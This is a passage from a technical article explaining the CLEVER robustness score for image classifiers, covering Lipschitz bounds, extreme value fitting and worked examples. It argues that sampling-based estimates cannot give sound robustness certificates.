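# Sampling-based Lipschitz estimates such as CLEVER, and why they are not certificates

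## What a robustness certificate needs from a Lipschitz constant

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is a score that estimates how far an input to a neural network classifier can move before the network's prediction changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack and that runs on large image classifiers. CLEVER divides the network's lead for its predicted class over a rival class by an estimate of how fast that lead can shrink as the input moves. That rate is a Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER estimates it from gradients at randomly chosen points around the input.

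The quotient is a proved safe distance only if its denominator is at least the true Lipschitz constant. A smaller denominator gives a guess, though it may be a good one. The reason is a short theorem that predates CLEVER.

### Attacks and certificates

A classifier takes a vector $x$ with $d$ entries (784 pixel values for the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set) and computes one score $f_i(x)$, or logit, for each class $i$. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation of an input $x_0$ is a small vector $\delta$ such that the prediction at $x_0+\delta$ differs from the prediction at $x_0$. Many trained networks have adversarial perturbations too small for a viewer to notice. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) add in *Lipschitz Thinking* that finding one takes fairly little computation, but that random perturbations rarely change the prediction unless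 they are large. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

"Small" needs a yardstick, and the usual one is a $p$-norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

A robustness figure means very little without its norm, because the same perturbation has different sizes in different norms. For example, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in the $\infty$-norm, 0.28 in the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length) and 7.84 in the 1-norm.

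The minimum adversarial distortion of $x_0$ is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which is the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest decision boundary. For networks built from ReLU units (which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$), even deciding whether the prediction stays the same throughout a ball of given size around $x_0$ is NP-complete, so in practice people compute upper and lower bounds on the minimum distortion.

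An attack searches for an adversarial perturbation. If it finds one, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum distortion needed to change the prediction, and anyone can check this bound by running the network once on the perturbed input. A certificate is a proven lower bound, a radius $r$ such that no perturbation smaller than $r$ changes the prediction. This claim covers infinitely many inputs, so no number of failed attacks can prove it. Researchers learned this slowly, as a series of defences withstood the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

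Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, requires a certifier to be sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that is not robust. A program that certifies nothing is sound, but Murray calls it vacuous. The difficulty is to stay sound while certifying radii large enough to be useful. A certificate guarantees only stability, whatever its radius. If the network confidently misclassifies $x_0$, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label throughout the certified neighbourhood.

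### The margin and how fast it can fall

Let $c$ be the class the network predicts at $x_0$ and $j$ some rival. The margin is the difference of their scores,

$$g(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x).$$

The margin $g$ is positive at $x_0$, and class $j$ can overtake class $c$ only where $g$ has fallen to zero. A limit on how steeply $g$ can fall therefore gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion.

That limit is the local Lipschitz constant. Take the ball $B_p(x_0,R)$ of all points within distance $R$ of $x_0$. The local Lipschitz constant of $g$ on this ball is the smallest number $L$ with

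$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|_p\quad\text{for all }x,y\in B_p(x_0,R).$$

As it stands this is a condition on every pair of points, which is awkward to work with. For a continuously differentiable $g$ there is an equivalent form that involves one point at a time:

$$L=\max_{x\in B_p(x_0,R)}\|\nabla g(x)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm on the gradient is the dual of the norm on the input. If every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ (so $p=\infty$), the worst first-order change in $g$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, which is the 1-norm of the gradient. For $p=2$, the dual is again the 2-norm.

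The proof that $L$ equals the maximum gradient norm has two steps. First, $L$ is at most that maximum. The ball is convex, so it contains the straight line from $y$ to $x$, and the total change in $g$ is the integral of $\langle\nabla g,\,x-y\rangle$ along that line. Hölder's inequality bounds each such product by $\|\nabla g\|_q\,\|x-y\|_p$, so the total change is at most the maximum gradient norm times the distance. Second, $L$ is at least that maximum. At the point where the gradient norm peaks, $g$ changes at exactly the rate $\|\nabla g\|_q$ along some direction of unit $p$-length, and a short enough step in that direction changes $g$ at nearly that rate. (If the peak lies on the edge of the ball, the step can start from a nearby interior point.) A ReLU network has kinks where no gradient exists, but Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU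 networks*, prove that the equality still holds if the gradient is replaced there by a generalized gradient, built from the limits of gradients at nearby smooth points.

This second form makes sampling tempting because backpropagation can quickly compute the gradient at any single point. The difficulty is that the form requires a maximum over all points in the region.

### Margin divided by L

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave what they describe as the first formal guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. They proved it with the integral and Hölder's inequality, much as above. Theorem 3.2 of Weng and colleagues reaches the same bound directly from the definition of the Lipschitz constant, and the argument fits in three lines. For any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le R$,

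$$\begin{aligned}
g(x_0+\delta)&\ge g(x_0)-|g(x_0+\delta)-g(x_0)|\\
&\ge g(x_0)-L\,\|\delta\|_p\\
&>0\quad\text{whenever }\|\delta\|_p<g(x_0)/L .
\end{aligned}$$

As long as $g$ is positive, class $j$ has not caught up with class $c$. Repeating this for every rival and keeping the smallest answer gives a radius inside which the prediction cannot change at all:

$$r=\min\Big\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j},\;R\Big\},$$

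where $L_j$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin over class $j$.

The cap at $R$ comes from the second line of the proof, which uses $L$ to compare $x_0$ with $x_0+\delta$. $L$ bounds the slope only inside the ball, and the margin might fall much faster outside it, so even if the quotient is $3R$, the proof only covers perturbations up to $R$. A larger ball raises the cap, but it may also increase $L$ and cannot reduce it, since the maximum is taken over more points. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore let $R$ vary and keep the value that gives the largest certified radius.

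Some versions of the theorem use a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores instead of one for each margin. The denominator then gains a factor of $2^{1/q}$, which is $\sqrt2$ for Euclidean distance, because the leading score can fall while the rival class's score rises.

The bound is exact for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere. For a nonlinear classifier it is usually pessimistic, because the proof assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way from $x_0$ to the boundary. A real network may be steep in one part of the ball and flatter along the path from $x_0$ to the nearest boundary point.

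### Which way the error may go

The exact $L$ of a large network is unknown, so the proof has to use another number $\hat L$ in its place. If $\hat L$ is larger than $L$, the second line of the proof remains true, since subtracting more only lowers the right-hand side, and the resulting radius is smaller but still guaranteed. If $\hat L$ is smaller than $L$, the second line and everything after it no longer follow. The radius might still be correct, because the theorem is conservative, but the calculation doesn't prove it. A certificate therefore needs a sound upper bound, which is a number proved to be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant for every network the method accepts.

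Overestimating the Lipschitz constant keeps a certificate valid but shrinks the certified radius, which makes it less useful. The easiest sound upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which holds over the whole input space and tends to be very large. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that even an accurate global constant is poorly suited to certification, because an ideally robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between classes, and those transitions alone determine the global constant. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which computes provable local bounds for deeper networks, reports a similar gain on one network, where the average certified radius was 6.14 times the one from the trivial global constant of about 236.

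The same asymmetry also affects smaller design choices. Layer-by-layer Lipschitz certifiers need the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration approaches this number from below and Gram iteration from above, and both can get arbitrarily close. Murray uses Gram iteration because even a slight underestimate would invalidate the proof, while a slight overestimate only makes the certified radius slightly smaller.

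Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network in the 1- or $\infty$-norm to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. A bound therefore cannot, in general, be sound, tight and fast to compute. Methods like CLEVER give up soundness in exchange for speed and estimates that are often close to the true constant.

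Even a sound upper bound on $L$ does not guarantee a correct certificate, because the theorem assumes real arithmetic and deployed networks round. Murray attacked a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic for its own calculations, and found false certificates at radii between roughly $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the radii people use in practice, the search found none on ordinary test images for three normally trained models. But after Murray planted large cancelling constants in the last layers of an MNIST network, 24 of the 9,549 images certified at radius 0.3 had a counterexample within that radius. Rounding therefore invalidated certificates on the ordinary models only at negligible radii, whereas an underestimate of $L$ can invalidate them without any tampering and has no comparable limit on its size.

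### A steep segment in one dimension

A one-variable example shows how large that error can get. Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$, with $x_0=0$, $R=1$ and a single rival class. The margin is 1 at $x_0$ and falls at rate 1 as $x$ increases, except between $x=0.3$ and $x=0.31$, where it falls at rate 100.

Moving right from zero, the margin declines gently to 0.7 at $x=0.3$. Then it plunges, and reaches zero after a further $0.7/100=0.007$. The prediction flips near $x=0.307$, which is the minimum adversarial distortion. (To the left the margin only grows.)

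The true local Lipschitz constant is 100, the steepest slope anywhere in the interval, so the theorem gives a certified radius of $1/100=0.01$. This radius is correct but about thirty times smaller than it could be. Shrinking the ball recovers nearly all of the loss. On $[-0.3,0.3]$ the steepest slope is 1, so the quotient is 1 and the certified radius is capped at 0.3, the radius of the ball. Using this smaller ball requires a proof that the slope never exceeds 1 inside it.

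We can instead estimate $L$ by drawing 100 points uniformly from $[-1,1]$, computing the slope at each and keeping the largest. The steep segment fills 0.01 of a total length of 2, so each point misses it with probability 0.995, and all hundred miss it with probability $0.995^{100}\approx0.61$. When they all miss, every sampled slope is exactly 1, so the estimate is $\hat L=1$ and the claimed radius is $\min\{1/1,\,1\}=1$, which is more than three times too large. In the other 39 per cent of runs, at least one point lands on the segment, the estimate is 100 and the claimed radius is 0.01, which is correct. A user who sees a hundred slopes of 1 can't tell whether the network has a steep segment. Fitting an extreme value distribution to the sample, as CLEVER does, doesn't help here, because a hundred identical values contain no trend to extrapolate.

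A narrower, steeper segment is harder to find by sampling. With width 0.001 and slope 1,000, the margin still falls by one unit and the prediction still flips just past 0.3, but a hundred samples now all miss the segment about 95 per cent of the time.

Checking the predictions at the sampled points would refute the claimed radius here, because about a third of the points lie to the right of 0.307, where the prediction has already flipped. A small change to the example removes that safeguard. If the slope is 100 again, and the margin climbs back at that slope from $x=0.31$ to $0.32$ before resuming its gentle decline, then the margin is negative only between 0.307 and 0.313 and positive everywhere else in the interval. With probability $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, a sample of 100 points contains neither a steep slope nor a changed prediction, and the claimed radius is still 1.

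## How CLEVER computes its score

The largest gradient norm in a sample never exceeds the true maximum and usually falls short of it by an unknown amount. To estimate the shortfall, CLEVER draws many separate batches of points, keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch, and extrapolates from the spread of these maxima to an upper limit. This method comes from global optimization, the search for the lowest point of a function over its whole domain.

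### Slopes between pairs of points

Several global optimization algorithms need the Lipschitz constant of the function they search. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, proposed estimating it from random slopes. For a function $h$ of one variable, the slope between points $x$ and $y$ is $|h(x)-h(y)|/|x-y|$, which never exceeds the Lipschitz constant. They showed that the largest slope in a sample of fixed size approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit. They therefore took the largest slope from each of many samples, fitted the distribution to these values, and used its upper limit to estimate the constant.

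A slope is the average rate of change between two points, so the slope between distant points can understate how steep the function is between them. In the first one-variable example, where the margin falls at rate 100 between $x=0.3$ and $x=0.31$, the slope between $x=0.2$ and $x=0.41$ is about 5.7. This slope reflects the steep segment, which gradients at the same two points would miss, but only a pair with both points inside the segment gives the full 100. *Spatiotemporal Tubes for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks in Unknown Systems* (2024), a control engineering paper that uses the slope method, therefore pairs only points within a distance $\alpha$ of each other. Its convergence result requires $\alpha$ to shrink to zero while the number of samples and the number of batches grow without limit.

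Slopes become worse estimates when there are many input variables, because the slope between two nearby points picks up only the part of the gradient that lies along the line joining them. In $d$ dimensions, a random line is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 1/28 for an MNIST image. Even for a linear function on that space, where a single gradient gives $L$ exactly, the largest slope among half a million random pairs would be only about $0.17L$. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that, for any function, the number of random evaluations needed to estimate its Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the dimension.

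Weng and colleagues therefore kept the extreme value fit and replaced the slopes with gradient norms. They also moved from functions of one variable to image classifiers with between 784 and 150,528 inputs. They differentiate the margin, whose Lipschitz constant is the "cross Lipschitz" constant in CLEVER's name.

They also ran the slope method as a baseline. On their convolutional MNIST network, with a random class as the target and distances in the 2-norm, the slope method gave an average radius of 9.6 before capping, compared with 1.2 for CLEVER. An attack found adversarial perturbations averaging 2.0 in size, so the slope-based radii were too large for at least some images. On the corresponding network for CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, the averages were 2.5 for the slope method, 0.15 for CLEVER and 0.37 for the attack.

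Slopes are still used when there is only recorded data and no network to differentiate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the same procedure for logged transitions of a controlled system. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) used it to bound the error of learned models of a quadrotor and a robot arm, and added two precautions that CLEVER lacks. Their algorithm tests the fit and returns a failure if the test rejects it. If the fit passes, the algorithm adds a multiple of the standard error to the fitted value, which CLEVER uses unadjusted. The multiple is chosen so that the result overestimates the true constant with a probability the user sets, though that probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches.

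### The three possible limits of a maximum

The extrapolation relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ be independent draws from one distribution, with $F(y)$ the probability that a single draw is at most $y$. Their maximum $M_n$ is at most $y$ exactly when every draw is, so

$$\Pr(M_n\le y)=F(y)^n .$$

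As $n$ grows, this distribution piles up at the top of the range of $Y$ and its shape disappears from view. To keep the shape visible, shift and stretch the maximum with constants $m_n$ and $s_n>0$ that depend on $n$. The theorem concerns the limit

$$\Pr\Big(\frac{M_n-m_n}{s_n}\le y\Big)=F(s_ny+m_n)^n\;\longrightarrow\;G(y).$$

If such a limit exists and is not concentrated on a single value, then $G$ must belong to one of three families:

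$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Gumbel:}\quad &G(y)=\exp\{-e^{-(y-a)/b}\}, && \text{all }y,\\
\text{Fréchet:}\quad &G(y)=\exp\Big\{-\Big(\frac{y-a}{b}\Big)^{-k}\Big\}, && y>a,\\
\text{reverse Weibull:}\quad &G(y)=\exp\Big\{-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{k}\Big\}, && y<a .
\end{aligned}$$

Outside the stated ranges, the Fréchet function is 0 and the reverse Weibull function is 1. Here $b$ and $k$ are positive.

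In CLEVER, the draws $Y_i$ are the gradient norms $\|\nabla g(x)\|_q$ at points chosen uniformly from the ball. These norms are bounded if the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant. Of the Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull distributions, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end, so Weng and colleagues fit that one and take its endpoint to be the local Lipschitz constant. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) uses the same argument for slopes. The argument is not conclusive, because a bounded variable can still have a Gumbel limit, as Smith and Weissman show in *Extreme Values* with the minima of a lognormal variable, and for some distributions no limit exists.

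### Location, scale and shape

The location $a$ of the reverse Weibull is its upper endpoint, the value at which $G$ reaches 1. The scale $b$ measures how far below the endpoint the maxima tend to fall. At $y=a-b$, $G$ equals $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, so about 63 per cent of the batch maxima lie within $b$ of the endpoint.

The shape $k$ depends on how much of the ball has a gradient norm close to the maximum. Suppose that for small $t$ the gradient norm exceeds $L-t$ on a fraction $Ct^k$ of the ball. A batch of $N_s$ points misses that region with probability

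$$(1-Ct^k)^{N_s}\approx\exp(-N_sC\,t^k).$$

This is a reverse Weibull distribution with location $L$, shape $k$ and scale $b=(N_sC)^{-1/k}$. Larger batches shrink the scale and move the maxima towards the endpoint $L$ but do not change $L$, so it can be worth estimating $L$ even from batches that never reach it.

The sample locates the endpoint well when $k$ is below 1, because many of the maxima then fall close to it. When $k$ is large, few do, and the fit has to extrapolate a long way. $k$ tends to be large in high dimensions. If the gradient norm has a single smooth peak inside the ball, the region where the norm is within $t$ of its maximum has a radius proportional to $\sqrt t$ and a volume proportional to $t^{d/2}$, so $k=d/2$. For an MNIST image $k$ would be 392, and doubling the batch size would shrink the gap between the maxima and the endpoint by only 0.2 per cent.

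### The algorithm

The targeted version of CLEVER estimates how far an image $x_0$ must move before a given rival class $j$ overtakes the predicted class $c$. Its inputs are the network, $x_0$, the two classes, the norm $p$, the radius $R$, the number of batches $N_b$ and the number of points per batch $N_s$.

1. Form the margin $g=f_c-f_j$, and set $q=p/(p-1)$, the exponent of the dual norm. Start an empty list $S$.
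2. Draw $N_s$ points uniformly and independently from the ball $B_p(x_0,R)$.
3. At each point, compute $\nabla g$ by backpropagation and take its $q$-norm.
4. Add the largest of these $N_s$ norms to $S$ and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $S$ holds $N_b$ batch maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to $S$ by maximum likelihood, and keep its location $\hat a$.
7. Return $\min\{g(x_0)/\hat a,\;R\}$.

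The untargeted version runs this once for every class other than $c$ and returns the smallest result. This score has the same form as the certified radius, with $\hat a$ in place of each $L_j$.

CLEVER splits the points into $N_b$ batches because fitting a distribution takes many maxima, and pooling all the points would give only one. Each batch maximum is usually smaller than the pooled maximum. Larger batches bring the distribution of the maxima closer to its limit, if one exists, and more batches make the fit more stable.

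Step 6 hides most of the difficulty. Write $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the batch maxima, with $n=N_b$. The fit looks for the $a$, $b$ and $k$ that maximize the log-likelihood

$$\ell(a,b,k)=n\ln k-nk\ln b+(k-1)\sum_{i}\ln(a-y_i)-\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{a-y_i}{b}\Big)^{k}.$$

The fit allows only values of $a$ above every $y_i$, so the fitted endpoint always exceeds the sampled maximum. This corrects the sampled maximum in the right direction, but the endpoint may still be below the true maximum.

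For a fixed $a$, fitting $b$ and $k$ is routine because the distances $a-y_i$ follow an ordinary Weibull distribution. The fitted values can then be used as starting values for the full search, as in *Example 5.6*, a worked Weibull estimation. Searching over $a$ is harder because the likelihood can have several local maxima, as Bartkutė and Sakalauskas (2008) point out in *The method of three-parameter Weibull distribution estimation*. It also has no overall maximum, because for any shape below 1 it grows without limit as $a$ moves down towards the largest observation. Smith and Weissman say one can either exclude those shapes or ignore the problem, since numerical routines rarely encounter it and usually settle on a local maximum. They add that the standard theory of the estimator's accuracy fails when the shape is 2 or less (in their notation, $\xi\le-\tfrac12$).

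Optimization is another way to look for large gradients. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) include extreme value theory in their review of current estimation methods, but they checked their own constants for common activation functions by using an optimizer to maximize the gradient norm. This search can find a peak that random points miss, though like sampling, it gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

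### An invented example

Suppose that ten batches gave the following maxima. The numbers are invented, and a real run would use far more batches:

$$5.7,\;6.3,\;6.6,\;7.0,\;7.2,\;7.5,\;7.7,\;8.0,\;8.4,\;8.9 .$$

Let the margin at $x_0$ be 1.91 and the sampling radius 5. Using the sampled maximum directly would give a radius of $1.91/8.9\approx0.215$.

The likelihood has an interior maximum at about $\hat a=9.55$, with scale 2.50 and shape 2.6. The scale is consistent with the sample, since the fitted distribution puts 37 per cent of the maxima below $9.55-2.50=7.05$ and four of the ten observed maxima are below that value. The extrapolation raises the Lipschitz estimate 7 per cent above the sampled maximum, which lowers the radius to a CLEVER score of $\min\{1.91/9.55,\,5\}=0.200$.

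The ten values hardly pin down the endpoint. For comparison, fix the endpoint at some other value, refit the scale and the shape, and see how probable the data become relative to the best fit:

| Endpoint | Best shape | Relative likelihood | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | 1.7 | 0.71 | 0.212 |
| 9.55 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 11.00 | 4.4 | 0.86 | 0.174 |

A Gumbel distribution, which has no endpoint, still reaches about half the likelihood of the best fit. With hundreds of batches, the likelihood distinguishes between candidate fits much better, provided the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution.

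Weng and colleagues checked this assumption with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions. They tested eleven networks with three kinds of target class and two norms. For ten of the networks, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull at the 5 per cent level for at least 98 per cent of images in every setting. For the other, an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units (whose output has both an upper and a lower limit), the share ranged from 93 to 98 per cent. They concluded from these results that the fitted location is a good estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

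That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test compares the two curves over the range of the observed maxima, and the endpoint lies above that range. In the invented example, a fit with an endpoint of 11 passes just as easily as one with an endpoint of 9.55. Estimating the parameters from the same data also brings the fitted curve closer to the observations, so the test is less likely to reject it. The high pass rates do show that the fitted shape is not grossly wrong for most of the batch maxima.

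### Settings and running time in 2018

Weng and colleagues used $N_b=500$, $N_s=1024$ and $R=5$ throughout, or 512,000 gradients for each image and target class. They computed targeted scores for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for 100 from ImageNet. Each image had three targets: a random class, the class the network considered least likely, and the class it ranked second, which is usually the easiest to reach. They also computed untargeted scores for 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

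On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, they timed one batch of 1,024 gradients for three ImageNet classifiers. Multiplying by the number of batches gives the time for one targeted score:

| Network | One batch | 500 batches | 50 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 24 min | 2.4 min |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 42 min | 4.2 min |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 74 min | 7.4 min |

The last column matters because Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for a reasonably accurate estimate. Going from 50 to 500 changed the scores very little on most networks. The exception was again the MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, for which they preferred 500. They advise starting with few batches and doubling the number until the score stays roughly the same. This rule can detect a noisy fit but not a steep region that every batch has missed, because the score is then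 stable at the wrong value.

An untargeted score takes much longer to compute when there are many classes. ImageNet classifiers distinguish 1,000, so running the algorithm separately for each of the 999 classes other than the one ResNet-50 predicts, with 500 batches each, would take about 29 days for one image.

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional Euclidean ball lies close to its surface, so with a radius of 5, fewer than one uniform sample in a million falls within distance 4.9 of an MNIST image. The sampled gradients therefore describe the network almost exactly five units away from the image, while the average untargeted scores on the four MNIST networks were all below 1 in the 2-norm. The theorem requires the maximum gradient norm over the entire ball, and half a million uniform samples give almost no information about the part of the ball where the score places the boundary.

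### A second-order score

The first-order bound assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate from the start. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives an alternative that uses the exact gradient at $x_0$, computed with one backward pass, and bounds how quickly the gradient can change from there. This requires the margin to be twice differentiable, as it is in networks with tanh, sigmoid or softplus units.

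By Taylor's theorem, for every perturbation $\delta$ there is a number $s$ between 0 and 1 with

$$g(x_0+\delta)=g(x_0)+\nabla g(x_0)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x_0+s\delta)\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $g$. Write $\gamma=g(x_0)$ for the margin, $\beta=\|\nabla g(x_0)\|_q$ for the gradient norm at the input, and $r=\|\delta\|_p$ for the size of the perturbation. Hölder's inequality limits the linear term to $\beta r$. For the quadratic term, let $\Lambda$ be the largest value in the ball of the induced norm $\|H(x)\|_{p,q}$, which is the greatest $q$-norm that $H(x)v$ can have for a vector $v$ of unit $p$-norm. Then

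$$g(x_0+\delta)\ge\gamma-\beta r-\tfrac12\Lambda r^2 .$$

The right-hand side starts at $\gamma$ and decreases as $r$ grows. Solving for the point where it reaches zero, and capping at the radius of the ball as before, gives

$$r_2=\min\Big\{\frac{-\beta+\sqrt{\beta^2+2\Lambda\gamma}}{\Lambda},\;R\Big\}.$$

(The theorem as printed has the $p$-norm of the gradient where its proof uses the $q$-norm. The two coincide for $p=2$, the only case in the experiments.)

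As $\Lambda$ shrinks to zero the quotient tends to $\gamma/\beta$, the exact answer for a linear margin. Leaving the cap aside, the second-order radius exceeds the first-order radius $\gamma/L$ exactly when

$$\Lambda<\frac{2L(L-\beta)}{\gamma}.$$

The second-order bound thus gives a larger radius when the gradient at the image is much smaller than the largest gradient in the ball and the curvature is modest. For example, with $\gamma=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\Lambda=4$, it gives a radius of 0.366. The first-order bound gives 0.4 if $L$ is 2.5, but 0.25 if $L$ is 4.

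For $p=2$ the induced norm is the spectral norm. The algorithm estimates it at each sampled point by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector aligns with the direction the Hessian stretches most. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima of these norms and uses the fitted endpoint in place of $\Lambda$.

Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer convolutional network with tanh units, trained on CIFAR-10 to a validation accuracy of 72.6 per cent. They computed both scores using 100 batches of 200 points.

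| Target class | Average first-order score | Average second-order score | Images with a larger second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |

They take the close averages as a sign that the scores agree, but the scores agree less closely on individual images. With the runner-up class as the target, the second-order score averaged 58 per cent higher than the first-order score on images where it was larger, and the first-order score averaged 77 per cent higher on the others. For the other two targets, the corresponding gaps averaged between 44 and 68 per cent.

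Weng and colleagues treat the larger score for a given image as better, provided it is below the distortion an attack has found, as all the averages here were. That would be right if the scores were proved lower bounds, because the larger of two valid bounds is also valid and more informative. But the scores are estimates, so choosing the larger also favours whichever one has underestimated its maximum by more.

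The second-order score can underestimate curvature in two ways. A finite sample may miss the points of greatest curvature, just as it may miss the steepest gradients, and power iteration approaches the Hessian's spectral norm from below at each sampled point. The method would fail completely on a ReLU network, which is linear between its kinks. The Hessian would be zero at almost every sampled point, so the score would become $\gamma/\beta$ (or $R$, if smaller) however sharply the margin bends at the kinks.

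## Why a finite sample of gradients cannot bound the maximum

CLEVER uses only a network's margin at $x_0$ and its gradients at the sampled points. Weng and colleagues concede that the gap between the largest sampled gradient norm and the true maximum is unknown, and they use extreme value theory to estimate it. But the fitted curve depends on the same gradients, so it cannot reflect a steep region (a part of the ball where the gradient norm is much larger than elsewhere) that left no trace in the sample.

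### Two networks that give the same sample

Take any ReLU network with margin $g$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the points where some method evaluates it, counting $x_0$ as one of them. Distances are Euclidean. Pick any unit vector $u$ and consider the $n$ numbers $u^\top(x_i-x_0)$, which say how far each point lies from the image along $u$. They all fall in the interval from $-R$ to $R$ and cut it into at most $n+1$ gaps, so at least one gap has length $2R/(n+1)$ or more. Let $t$ be the midpoint of that gap and let $w$ be less than half its length. Now define

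$$s(x)=\frac{H}{w}\Big[\max(0,z+w)-2\max(0,z)+\max(0,z-w)\Big],\qquad z=u^\top(x-x_0)-t .$$

This function is zero outside the strip $|z|<w$. Inside the strip it rises to $H$ with slope $H/w$, then falls back to zero with slope $-H/w$. It takes three hidden ReLU units to build. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three-unit spike in its proofs that checking networks is hard.

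The second network has margin $g-s$. Every evaluated point lies outside the strip, so the two networks have the same margins, gradients and second derivatives at each of these points and in a small neighbourhood around it. Inside the strip, the second network has a slope of at least $H/w-L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the first. If $H$ also exceeds the largest value of $g$ in the ball, the second network changes its prediction in the middle of the strip.

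Any rule that turns the sampled values into a bound $B$ returns the same $B$ for both networks. Since $H$ is free, we can choose it so that $H/w>B+L$, which makes $B$ too small for the second network. A safety factor doesn't help, because if the rule doubles $B$, a taller spike makes $2B$ too small as well. So no rule that uses only the samples can give a sound upper bound, meaning one that holds for every network the rule accepts.

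Choosing each new point based on the gradients at earlier points doesn't help either. If we run such a method on the first network and record the points it visits, we can build the second network's spike to avoid them. With any random numbers held fixed, the method gets the same gradients at every step on the second network, so it visits the same points and misses the spike. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adaptive method of this type and states that it always returns a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, though it claims that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows.

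Even that weaker claim looks doubtful for the rule as printed. The algorithm splits the domain into subregions and draws the next point from the one with the highest index, which is the largest gradient norm seen there plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the spread of the norms seen there and shrinks as the number of samples grows. On a ReLU network, a subregion's first eleven samples can easily all have the same gradient. The spread and the bonus are then zero. If another subregion has already produced a larger norm, the algorithm never samples this one again, so it cannot find any steep part that those eleven samples missed.

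The two-network argument applies only to rules that use samples alone. A program that reads the weights would detect three extra units with enormous coefficients. The argument also shows only that the sample can't exclude such a network. Ordinary training has no particular reason to produce a spike exactly where no sample was taken, so the argument doesn't show how often a sampled estimate is badly wrong.

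### What the extreme value fit adds

The fit is another such rule. Both networks produce the same batch maxima, so they get the same fitted endpoint and the same CLEVER score.

This is consistent with the limit theorem for maxima. The theorem applies to the true distribution of gradient norms, including the steep region, but it describes the limit as batch size grows, and CLEVER's batches hold only 1,024 points. Suppose the steep region fills one millionth of the ball. Then about one batch in a thousand contains a point from it, and the other 999 maxima come entirely from the rest of the ball. The steep region starts to shape the distribution of maxima only when a typical batch holds a million points or more. Drawing more batches of 1,024 mostly gives a more precise fit to the wrong curve.

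Extrapolation works when the largest gradient norms become rarer towards the maximum in the same way as the slightly smaller norms in the sample. But a network might have norms up to 9 over nearly the whole ball and a norm of 100 on a tiny part of it. If the samples all miss that part, their maxima might fall between 7 and 9, and extrapolation would give an estimate a little above 9, just as it would if the steep part did not exist.

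When one batch does hit the steep part, the fitted endpoint jumps from about 9 to above 100, because it must exceed every observed maximum, and the score falls by a factor of more than ten. Two runs with different random seeds can therefore give very different scores for the same image. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, since the run with the lower score sampled the steep part and the other did not.

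### How likely a miss is

If a steep region fills a fraction $v$ of the ball, a uniform sample of $n$ points misses it completely with probability

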